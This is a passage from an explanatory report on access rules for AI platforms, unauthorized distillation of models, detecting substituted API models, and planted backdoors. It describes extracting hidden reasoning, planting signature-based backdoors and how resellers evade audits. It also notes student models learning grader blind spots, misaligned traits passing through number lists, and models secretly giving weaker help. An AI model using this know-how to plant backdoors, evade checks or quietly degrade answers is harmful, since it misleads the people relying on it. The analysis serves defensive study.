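The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, suspects Meta of something close to this. Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses so that companies whose main product is an AI assistant could no longer offer it through the app, but kept its own assistant there. The Commission opened an investigation in December 2025. In February 2026 it told Meta that the change appeared to be an abuse of a dominant position, and that it intended to order Meta to let the rivals back in while the investigation continued. The next month Meta offered to admit them in Europe for a year, for a fee. An order to open a service may achieve little if the operator can charge any price.

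The Commission has also acted on Android, Google's phone operating system, under the EU's Digital Markets Act. This law applies to a few very large companies, called gatekeepers, and the Commission doesn't have to prove an abuse first. A gatekeeper that runs an operating system must let other companies' services use the same features as its own, free of charge. In January 2026 the Commission began to specify what this means for AI on Android, where Google's Gemini can use phone features that rival assistants can't. The law lets Google take measures to protect the system's integrity if they are necessary and proportionate.

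The idea of a duty to share is much older than AI. In an early case in 1993, the European Commission found that Sealink, which ran both the harbour at Holyhead in Wales and ferries from it, had abused its position by denying a rival ferry company fair access. In 1998, in *Bronner*, the EU's highest court set a demanding test for such cases. The refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access, the service must be indispensable to that company, and the refusal must have no objective justification.

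The court relaxed the test in 2025. Google had refused to make a car-charging app work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. The court held that the app's maker did not have to show that Android Auto was indispensable, because Google had built it for other companies' apps to use. Google could still refuse if making the app work was technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security, and it could ask for fair payment. By the same reasoning, a company that has opened its assistant or registry to other companies' agents would find it harder to refuse a single rival than if it had always kept the system private.

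The case for requiring operators to open access is that they can otherwise use their control of a channel to win in a different market. If a phone's built-in assistant sends every booking to its maker's own agent, users may never try a better travel agent from another company. They also can't choose who acts for them. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which campaigns for free speech, welcomed the Perplexity ruling partly for the sake of journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study large platforms. Operators have mixed motives for refusing access. TechSpot notes that Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in a year, about a tenth of its revenue, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest batteries would bypass the adverts.

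The security argument against letting agents in is that an agent with customers' passwords can do damage quickly and in many accounts at once. If an attacker's hidden text redirected a popular agent, the operator would have to deal with the false orders even though it had never agreed to give the agent access. The operator can watch traffic across all its accounts, so it is often the first to notice an attack. These concerns support conditions on access more than a complete ban. An operator could require agents to identify themselves, limit how fast they act and ask the user to confirm each purchase.

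But an agent has good reason to hide its identity if identifying itself gets it blocked, as Perplexity's would have been. A rule that agents must identify themselves will work better if operators aren't allowed to block an agent just because a competitor made it. We can check an operator's motives by seeing whether it applies the same security rules to its own agent.

The investment argument against forced sharing is that companies will spend less on building something if they have to share it with rivals. The US Supreme Court took this view in *Verizon v. Trinko* in 2004, adding that forced sharing makes courts act as central planners, setting prices and terms. Partly for that reason, US courts rarely order a company to deal with a competitor. The argument seems stronger for AI models than for the channels the Commission is trying to open. A model's abilities come mostly from its maker's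 spending, and a rival that could buy unlimited answers might copy many of them. Much of WhatsApp's value comes from how many people already use it, which an outside assistant can't copy.

These duties fall on companies that are already powerful, so they could help the makers of outside systems reach customers through a dominant system's platform, but they would rarely help the dominant system gain access to a smaller company's model. The freight planner's owner might have a case against the only harbour on a coast, because such a harbour can be dominant in its own small market, but a customs broker with fifty competitors could refuse.

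## Learning another system's abilities from its outputs

The freight planner pays for every unloading forecast it gets from the port's agent, and the port authority can cancel the planner's key at any time. The planner could avoid both problems through distillation, by training its own model (the student) on forecasts from the port's agent (the teacher).

Distillation lies between calling a system and copying its weights. If the planner only calls the port's agent, the planner's weights stay the same and it loses the ability when it loses access. If it had the agent's weights, it would have all of the agent's abilities, including those no query had covered. A distilled student keeps the ability in its own weights, but it learns only what the collected answers reveal. If the planner's queries never covered grain ships, the student has to extrapolate from what it learned about container ships.

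Distillation is ordinary and often authorized. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image model into smaller ones. OpenAI sells distillation tools to its own customers. The dispute is over distillation without permission. Companies have little protection against it even if they guard their weights well, because a distiller doesn't need the weights.

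### Learning from probabilities and from text

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave distillation its name in 2015. Their student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer, as well as from which answer was right. In a language model, the student sees a question and the start of the teacher's reply, then predicts the next token. Training tries to minimize

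*L* = −Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*)

where *p*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the student's, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Adding up *L* over all positions gives the loss for the whole reply. At each position, it is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

Suppose the next word is the day a ship will finish unloading. The teacher gives Thursday 70%, Friday 25% and Wednesday 5%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.87, and the lowest possible value is 0.75. Comparing the two sets of probabilities shows that the student's is too low for Thursday and far too high for Wednesday.

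With text alone, the planner sees only the word the teacher wrote, *y*, and the loss becomes

*L* = −log *q*(*y*)

If the word is "Thursday", the loss is 0.69, and the student could reduce it to zero by giving "Thursday" a probability of 1. Averaged over many samples from the teacher, this loss equals the first one, so in principle the student can learn the same thing from text, but it needs far more replies. Even if the planner asked the same question 20 times, "Wednesday" would have a 36% chance of never appearing.

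A distiller would normally ask many similar questions instead of repeating one, and let the student average over them. Text also has the advantage of working between any two models. Different companies' models often split text into tokens differently, so one model's probabilities may not match another's vocabulary.

### The teacher as a grader

A student can also learn from the teacher's judgements. The teacher scores the student's attempts at a task, and the scores serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. Sakana AI also used reinforcement learning to train Fugu-Ultra, but the rewards came from checking answers instead of from another company's model. CNAS points out that it takes a capable grader to judge whether a student has converted a large program to another language with every feature intact, but not to check that 1 + 2 = 3.

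A score contains much less information than a written answer, but it concerns the student's own work, so it reflects mistakes the student actually makes. It also leaves the student free to find its own methods. A freight plan may be easier to judge than to write, so a student could in principle learn to plan better than its grader. However, the student may also learn to produce whatever gets high marks, including errors the grader doesn't notice.

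CNAS says a stronger model can also write new training tasks and remove errors from training data. Like grading, these uses don't require seeing how the stronger model reasons. A company that hides its model's reasoning traces therefore protects only part of what a rival could learn from it.

### What reasoning traces add

The reasoning traces are still valuable, because a final answer often omits the steps that a student model most needs to learn. OpenAI shows users only a summary of the traces. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) tested how much difference this makes. The attack success rate fell from 54% to 0.2% in internal tests, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

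OpenAI had a teacher model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra do programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two student models from the same starting model, one on the summaries and the other on the full traces, and gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning. It tested the students on two security tests, SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known software flaws.

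| Test and condition | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench, after, with little room to reason | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The students could use about 520,000 tokens for reasoning, except in the third row, where the limit was about 16,000 and the student trained on summaries did better. Perhaps the full traces had taught the other student to reason at length, and the limit cut it off before it finished. OpenAI concludes that protecting traces limits how much ability a rival can acquire. The evidence supports this for long tasks, though it comes from one starting model and from a company that has a commercial reason to hide its traces. Both students were distilled,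 so the experiment doesn't measure how much the summaries alone taught.

A student model may be able to learn without the teacher's real reasoning traces. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) used public traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, to train a model to write plausible reasoning that leads from a question to a known answer. They applied it to answers and summaries from GPT-5 mini, then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its output.

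| Training given to the small model | MATH500 (mathematics) | JEEBench (entrance-exam science and mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries | 56.8% | 11.7% |
| The answers with reconstructed reasoning | 77.6% | 42.3% |

The rise from 56.8% to 77.6% is the difference between two trained student models, the first of which performed worse after training than before. The second still improved on the original model, by 6.4 points on MATH500 and 14 on JEEBench. The reconstructed reasoning didn't have to match GPT-5 mini's actual reasoning to produce these gains.

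Some of the gain probably came from DeepSeek-R1. In further tests with GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, Zhang and colleagues also trained the small model on DeepSeek-R1's traces alone. It scored 72.2% on MATH500 and 43.7% on JEEBench, compared with 76.0% and 43.7% when trained on reconstructed reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini added little because DeepSeek-R1, an open model, was equally good. With a much weaker open model, the small model scored 73.2% on MATH500 when trained on reconstructed reasoning and 63.2% when trained directly on the open model's traces.

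The amount of data also mattered. The small model scored 67.0% on MATH500 after 5,000 questions to GPT-5.4 mini, below its original score, and 80.8% after 15,000. Collecting 10,000 answers cost $173. The small model did not beat its original score on a programming test, though. Hiding traces evidently makes distillation less productive in some subjects but doesn't prevent it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

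A student model, trained on another model's outputs, can pick up more than its trainer intended. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they named subliminal learning. They told a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls, had it write lists of numbers, and discarded any list that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists. Asked for its favourite animal, this student answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

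A teacher model that had learned to behave badly also passed on some of its harmful tendencies through lists of numbers, even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Inspecting the training data would not have revealed the problem, because the trait was not in the meaning of the text.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A likely explanation is that giving a model a trait slightly changes its weights, which slightly changes the number lists it writes. A student that started with the same weights as the teacher can best imitate those lists by making a similar change, which brings the trait with it. In a student with different starting weights, the change that best fits the lists has no particular connection with owls. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single, very small training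 step. They also found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which appear to have started from the same weights, could pass traits to each other.

A dominant system that distilled an unrelated company's model would therefore run little risk of this kind. The risk would be greater if both systems had started from the same open-weight model, or if the outside system descended from an early version of the dominant one.

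Faults that are visible in a model's outputs can pass between any two models. If the port's forecasts are always too optimistic about its own terminal, the planner's student will learn the same bias. Good behaviour may not pass as easily. A student trained only on successful programming answers has no examples of the teacher refusing to help with an attack, so it may learn to program without learning to refuse such requests. OpenAI and Anthropic both give this as a reason to treat unauthorized distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

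### The campaigns that came to light in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models through a combined total of more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading for reinforcement learning |
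| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, programming, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming agents, tool use and orchestration |

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest but used the widest range of methods. Some requests had Claude score answers against a list of criteria, the grading method described above. Others asked Claude for acceptable replacements for politically sensitive questions, probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer users away from those subjects.

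MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. If a distiller can switch models this quickly, releasing better models gives a company little protection, because each release also gives its rivals a better model to learn from. The rivals still need time and computing power to train on the outputs they collect.

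Anthropic says it is highly confident in naming the three companies. It cites network addresses, data attached to the requests, and in some cases matching observations by other companies. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with MiniMax's public product plans. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence because it is in Anthropic's records.

In September, OpenAI described another campaign, in which users tried to obtain hidden reasoning. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. It saw 16,000 suspicious requests from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 users were involved by the time it stopped the campaign on 28 July. OpenAI has not said how many requests succeeded. It attributed a core part of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical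 evidence, so this accusation is harder to assess than Anthropic's.

Definitions of such campaigns also differ. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as the "systematic and unauthorized use of one model's outputs or reasoning" to train or improve another. CNAS restricts the term to distillation done for a foreign adversary or for organizations under that adversary's jurisdiction. If a dominant American system secretly distilled an American rival, the distillation would fit OpenAI's definition but not CNAS's.

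### Defences and what they cost customers

Both companies report large improvements since the summer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new measures cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. A distiller would then need 10 to 100 times as many requests to collect the same amount, which would give Anthropic more chances to notice the campaign.

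OpenAI tested its defences with six AI models acting as attackers. They could adapt their tactics but had only the information available to an outside user. They obtained reasoning from earlier questions in 54.0% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra with its original defences, and in 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. At a rate of 0.2%, 16,000 attempts would succeed about 32 times.

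The companies made these measurements themselves. OpenAI also changed the model and the defences together, so its test can't separate their effects. A low rate against known kinds of attack may not last. OpenAI called the method in the July campaign novel, and outside researchers reported a similar weakness to the company only in August.

The defences also affect legitimate customers, in at least four ways:

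- **Mistaken blocks.** Anthropic puts the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly stops below 0.1%. That could still be up to 1,000 in every million, and 日本時事新聞 notes that Anthropic charges for requests it blocks. OpenAI's report gives no comparable figure.
- **Lost reasoning.** Developers often shorten or replace old messages to save money in a long conversation. With OpenAI's newest models, this causes the API to discard the reasoning that came after the change. The model may have to work things out again, which takes longer, costs more and can produce a worse answer. Developers can avoid this by only adding to the conversation or by using OpenAI's own tool to compress it.
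- **Less oversight.** O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them, because a trace is often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. If the port's agent misreads a cargo list, the planner might spot the mistake in a full trace but miss it in a summary.
- **Help that is worse without notice.** In June Anthropic announced safeguards in Claude Fable 5 against customers using it to develop competing models. A passage quoted by Willison (2026) explains that users will not see these safeguards, which limit how effective the model is. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

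The last of these could matter a great deal to a dominant system, which would be an obvious target. If an outside system deliberately gave it weak answers, the dominant system might underestimate the outside system's abilities.

A company could also rewrite its traces before publishing them so that students learn less from them. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) investigate this in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, along with adding a hidden mark that could later show where a student's training data came from. Zhang and colleagues point out that a distiller can ignore the published trace and reconstruct its own from the answer. They don't know whether a hidden mark would survive this.

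### How much does distillation explain Chinese models' strength?

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the benefit from distillation as the core question raised by the February accusations. Anthropic says the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It argues that this strengthens the case for export controls on chips, because the progress doesn't show that the controls have failed and because large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips.

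CNAS agrees, mostly on indirect evidence. The companies invested heavily in these campaigns in a very competitive market, and getting nothing in return would be a "remarkable strategic error". A former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that the practice is widespread, and a researcher at Fudan University has urged Chinese companies to stop relying on shortcuts. Epoch AI has found that distillation improves some models' scores on particular tests. This evidence makes it likely that distillation helps, but not that it explains most of the progress.

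The volume of data is a little more informative. CNAS quotes an estimate by Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It compares this with Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for the examples that DeepSeek-R1 learned to imitate. A third of Lambert's total would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude, though CNAS says that even a third would be larger by "orders of magnitude".

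The three companies' shares of the exchanges were also very unequal. DeepSeek had about 1%, or roughly 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens if its exchanges were of average length, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate for R1. MiniMax's share was more than 80 times DeepSeek's. Claude may therefore have contributed a lot to MiniMax's models and much less to DeepSeek's. However, Anthropic may not have found every campaign, and even a small number of grading requests can be valuable.

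Test scores can't show how much distillation has helped Chinese models. CNAS notes that these models come closest to American ones in programming and science and lag further behind on abstract puzzles. This could be because programming skill is easier to distil, or because Chinese companies put their limited resources into the most profitable skills. Measuring the effect of distillation properly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and CNAS estimates that suitable training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

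### Law and government action

Most of the companies' legal protection comes from their contracts. OpenAI's rules, which it tightened on 20 November 2026, bar anyone building a substitute for its models from using the models or their output to create training data, grade answers or filter examples. The rules also cover people who do this for someone else without training a model themselves.

Distillation may break a contract without breaking any law. *License to Distill*, an analysis from the investment firm Variant, interprets Anthropic's word "illicit" as effectively a claim that distillation is illegal, and questions that claim. Copyright is an awkward basis for such a claim in the United States because it protects only works with a human author, and a model wrote the answers. Opening accounts under false names may itself be unlawful, but that would not provide a case against a distiller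 that used its own name or bought the answers from other customers.

The US government has so far relied mostly on warnings and proposals. In April 2026 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, in which it described industrial-scale campaigns by foreign organizations, mainly in China, and promised to help American companies defend themselves. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill to identify and punish those responsible. In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on another bill, which would have NIST, the federal standards agency, help companies counter such campaigns.

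The strongest measure under discussion was to put Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell to them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the US government had not done this by mid-October and had no comprehensive policy on distillation. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

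Governments have reason to define the offence carefully. A broad ban on training with another model's outputs would prohibit a lot of normal research, and much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models anyway. A narrow ban on obtaining outputs through fraud would be easier to justify, but it would not cover outputs that users have published.

### What a dominant system would gain

In all of these campaigns, the student was probably weaker than the teacher. A system that is dominant in ability would be in the opposite position. It could learn from an outside system only where the outside system does better, so the possible gain is

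gain = share of tasks × (teacher's score − student's score)

Suppose a rival scores 80% on customs disputes, the dominant system scores 50%, and these disputes make up 5% of the dominant system's tasks. Matching the rival on these disputes would raise the dominant system's overall score by 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 points. A weaker company whose model trailed its teacher by 30 points on every task could gain up to 30 points from distillation.

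To get even this small gain, the dominant system first has to find out where the rival is better, because training on the rival's other answers could make the dominant system worse. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one open model scored 81.4% on MATH500, while the small Qwen model scored 71.2%. Training Qwen directly on the other model's traces still lowered its score to 63.2%.

Researchers at OpenAI tried the reverse in 2023, training strong models on labels from much weaker ones. The strong models usually did better than the weak ones, but not as well as when they were trained on correct answers. If a dominant system can check its own work on customs disputes, it may do better to practise on real cases than to imitate a rival that gets a fifth of them wrong.

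Distilling weaker systems would make sense in some cases. The 5% of tasks where a weaker system is better might be worth far more than the rest, or ten rivals might each be 30 points better in a different 5%, raising the possible gain to 15 points. If the system were dominant because of market power rather than ability, like a mediocre assistant built into every phone, it would have as much to learn as any other weak student model.

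Learning an outside system's ability also makes that system less useful as a second opinion. A planner that has learned from the port's forecasts will tend to make the port's mistakes, so the two will agree even when both are wrong.

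## Trusting answers from a system that cannot be inspected

Suppose the planner decides against distillation and keeps buying forecasts from the port's agent. It receives a reply forecasting that a ship will finish unloading at noon on Thursday. Before booking forty trucks, the planner has to find out whether the port's usual agent or a cheaper substitute wrote the forecast, whether the forecast is right, whether anyone is trying to mislead it, and whether the reply contains instructions that could make the planner do something other than book trucks.

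Settling one of these questions doesn't settle the others. The genuine agent can be wrong, and an accurate forecast can come with a harmful instruction. The planner is far more capable than the port's agent, but that mainly helps it check whether the answer is right, and only if the answer depends on reasoning rather than on crane data the planner can't see.

### Detecting a substituted model

A company that sells a model through an API can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model without telling customers, who see only the text they receive. The substitute might be a smaller model or a quantized copy, which stores each weight with less precision and so needs less memory.

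The best evidence that services substitute one model for another comes from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell models such as GPT-5 in places where the maker doesn't offer them. They found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints (addresses each advertised as serving one model) from three popular services, and 11 failed a test of the model's identity. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. The failure rate may not apply to the other 14 services. The identity test gives only probable evidence of substitution, but the drop on MedQA would matter to a hospital whatever caused it.

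Simple tests often fail to show which model is answering. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify themselves. The models usually gave the right family and maker but almost never the right size, and a hidden instruction could make a model claim to be a different one. Standard benchmarks were little better at exposing quantized copies. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its quantized copy 77.8%.

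*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the problem as the standard statistical one of deciding whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The auditor collects answers from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, then measures how much the two sets differ. Cai and colleagues found that this works poorly when the provider mixes models. When a quantized copy wrote a fifth of the answers, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one.

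Newer tests do better. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) has the auditor run its own copy of the advertised model and calculate how surprising that copy finds each response:

*z* = Σₜ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σₜ*σ*ₜ²)

Here *s*ₜ is the surprise at token *t* (minus the logarithm of its probability), *H*ₜ is the average surprise expected under the model's predictions at that point, and *σ*ₜ² is the variance. Text from the advertised model should give values of *z* near 0. Unusual settings at an honest provider shift all the values together, so the auditor first adjusts the temperature, which controls how random the output is, until the values centre on 0. The auditor then counts the responses with *z* above 3. Too many suggest that part of the batch came from another model.

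With 200 requests, about 20 of which went to a substitute model, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged honest providers in at most 6.9% of audits, and an audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. But under ordinary user settings, it almost never caught one substitute, an earlier release of the same model on the developer's own platform. The test also requires the advertised model's weights, so it can't be used for closed models such as GPT-6 Astra.

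*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that checks whether a reseller is serving the closed model it advertises, based on how often the model gives each answer to a repeated question. Asked to pick a number from a list, one model might choose 7 in 60% of its answers and another in 35%. With 50 answers, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The audit asks five such questions 50 times each and costs less than five cents. It easily detected most of the substitutions in a test of 240 pairings of an advertised model and a substitute. However, a reseller that recognizes the questions can evade the audit by sending them to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one.

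This test compares a reseller with the maker's official API, so it can't show whether the maker is honest. The port's agent is unique, so there is no official version to compare it with. The planner could still record the agent's favourites while assessing its accuracy, then repeat the questions each week. A change would be a reason to reassess the agent, but not to accuse the port of fraud. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared providers of the same model, and its test flagged 14 of 15 pairs because of real differences in quantization and low-level software.

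### Answers that are cheap to check

Some answers are hard to produce but easy to check. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks every step. Suppose the planner asks an outside system to prove that some booking software can never assign one berth to two ships at once. If the kernel accepts the proof, the planner can rely on it regardless of who wrote it or why.

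The planner still has to read the statement the proof establishes. A correct proof about ships of the same size would not cover a mix of large and small ones. The planner also has to look for added axioms, because a proof can assume the difficult part.

The planner can quickly confirm that a truck schedule never puts a truck in two places at once, but not that the schedule is the cheapest possible. The outside system could help by supplying a lower bound on the cost, with a calculation that the planner can check. If the schedule costs $100,000 and the calculation shows that no schedule costs less than $97,000, the planner is overpaying by at most about 3%.

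The planner can check an unloading forecast too, but only after the trucks have arrived. Advice on whether to abandon a port for the next five years is harder to check, since nobody may ever learn what would have happened otherwise. The planner can check the facts behind such advice or consult another system, though the two systems may share errors. It can also work out its own answer. A dominant system would be good at that, but if it could do so easily, it had little reason to ask. The outside system is most useful when it has something the planner lacks, such as live crane data, but that is also when the planner's greater ability helps least in checking the answer.

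### What spot checks can find

If checking every answer costs too much, the planner can check a random sample. If a share *q* of answers are bad, the probability that *n* checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 2% of the answers are bad (*q* = 2%), 149 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad answer. So if 149 checks find nothing wrong, the planner can be fairly confident that fewer than 2% of the answers are bad. This assumes that a check never misses a bad answer. If each check catches only 80% of bad answers, the planner needs 186 checks for the same confidence.

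A small number of checks is unlikely to find a rare fault. If a fault appears once in a million inputs, 149 checks have about a 0.015% chance (one in 6,700) of finding it. A 95% chance would require about three million checks.

The provider also must not be able to predict which answers will be checked. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognizes benchmark questions and sends only those to the good model. The planner can prevent this by choosing which answers to check only after they have come back. Even so, 149 good forecasts for ordinary ships are weak evidence about the one forecast the port has most to gain from falsifying.

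### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A one-in-a-million fault may never do much harm if it arises by accident, but someone who plants one can choose the input that triggers it, so its rarity no longer protects anyone. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants a tiny change to their forms, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

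Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for every training method, there is a way to plant a backdoor of this kind so that no efficient tester can distinguish the altered model from the original just by sending inputs. An efficient tester is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

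The method uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The trainer adds a signature checker to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. Ordinary inputs fail the check, so the model answers them normally. To trigger the backdoor, the trainer replaces the second part with a valid signature of the first, and the checker then changes the answer. A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. Seeing earlier triggers doesn't help, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

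They also proved a stronger result for a much narrower class of models. For certain networks with one hidden layer, even a tester who has all the weights and the training data can't efficiently detect the backdoor. The trainer uses the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The main version of the result assumes that some problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve.

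*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a weakness in that version, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out. Someone without the key can efficiently do better than the key's owner at finding inputs that fool the model, so the backdoor gives its owner no special power. The paper's own construction does give the owner such a power, and it works in networks with many layers. But it requires a fixed random first layer, limits on how much the later layers stretch or shrink differences, and whole-number inputs. It also has a different effect, making two very different inputs produce nearly the same output. The paper describes an earlier extension to language models as far from practical. The stronger results therefore don't show that someone could hide a backdoor in today's leading models from a person who has the weights.

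Some backdoors are easier to expose. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only add examples with false labels to the training data. If training on those examples taught the model to recognize the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognize it by repeating the training. But Kaneko's defender has the model's weights and examples of the trigger, and the planner has neither.

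The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December don't overturn these theorems. The black-box result requires only that some one-way function exists, so a trainer could switch to a different signature scheme. The stronger result depends on lattice problems, which also underlie several of the newer US post-quantum standards. The companies say their findings don't affect those standards, so this assumption probably still holds too.

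The planner can sometimes weaken a backdoor without finding it. It could send the same request several times with small random changes to the cargo weights and average the forecasts, which requires no access to the model's parameters. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this averaging blocks triggers much smaller than the random changes. But a trainer who knows the size of the random changes can use a larger trigger, and larger random changes make the forecasts less accurate.

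### Telling deception from error

None of these tests shows why an answer is wrong, but the direction of the errors gives some evidence. Suppose 20 of the port's forecasts were badly wrong, and 17 of them were too early, so trucks had to wait in the port's paid parking. If early and late errors were equally likely, 17 or more early ones would occur only about once in 780 such sets, so the forecasts are almost certainly biased.

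The bias may still be unintentional. The port could have trained its agent on optimistic records from its own terminal managers. The planner only needs to know the size of the bias to correct the forecasts, but the cause matters more for predicting what the agent will do next. To investigate the cause, the planner could compare forecast errors on cheap and valuable shipments. An unintentional bias should affect both alike, while a deliberate one would probably appear where the port gains most and expects no check.

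This comparison needs a lot of data, and a system that answers honestly a thousand times and lies only about the largest contract leaves no pattern to find. The company behind a system may also be the reason its answers are unreliable. For example, Anthropic's hidden limits on customers who use Fable 5 to develop competing models would look from outside like ordinary weakness in the model. A dominant system might spot suspicious patterns better than people do, but it can't find evidence in answers that contain none.

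### Hardware attestation

The port could help the planner by running its agent on hardware that can prove what software it is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware encrypts the agent's memory so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter it. When the software starts, the hardware measures what it loads and signs the result. The planner can trace the signature back to the chip's manufacturer and compare the measurement with the one it expects.

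The planner therefore needs to know which measurement to expect. The port could publish the measurement of a version that an independent auditor has examined, without giving the planner the weights. Alternatively, the planner could test the agent thoroughly in March and then require the same measurement every time, so that the March results still apply in June.

Attestation slows a model only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one chip and found that attestation reduced total output by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown at under 7% for a model of that size and near zero for one with 70 billion weights. It also warns that makers of this hardware have accepted weaker protection against physical attacks in return for speed. That could matter here because the port owns the building where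 the chips run. The planner also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Cryptographic proofs of computation

A proof of computation relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. The port first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that locks in the weights without revealing them. With each forecast, it sends a proof that those weights produced the forecast from the given input.

To build the proof, software rewrites the model's calculations as equations over a finite set of numbers. A language model's calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, and each entry in the resulting matrix is a sum. A method called sumcheck lets the planner verify a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. The planner sends a random challenge in each round, and a port that had cheated would almost certainly give an inconsistent reply.

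Checking such a proof takes between milliseconds and a few seconds. Producing it is the expensive part, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, show in their review of existing systems:

| What the proof covers | Model size (weights) | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| Processing 2,048 tokens once | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
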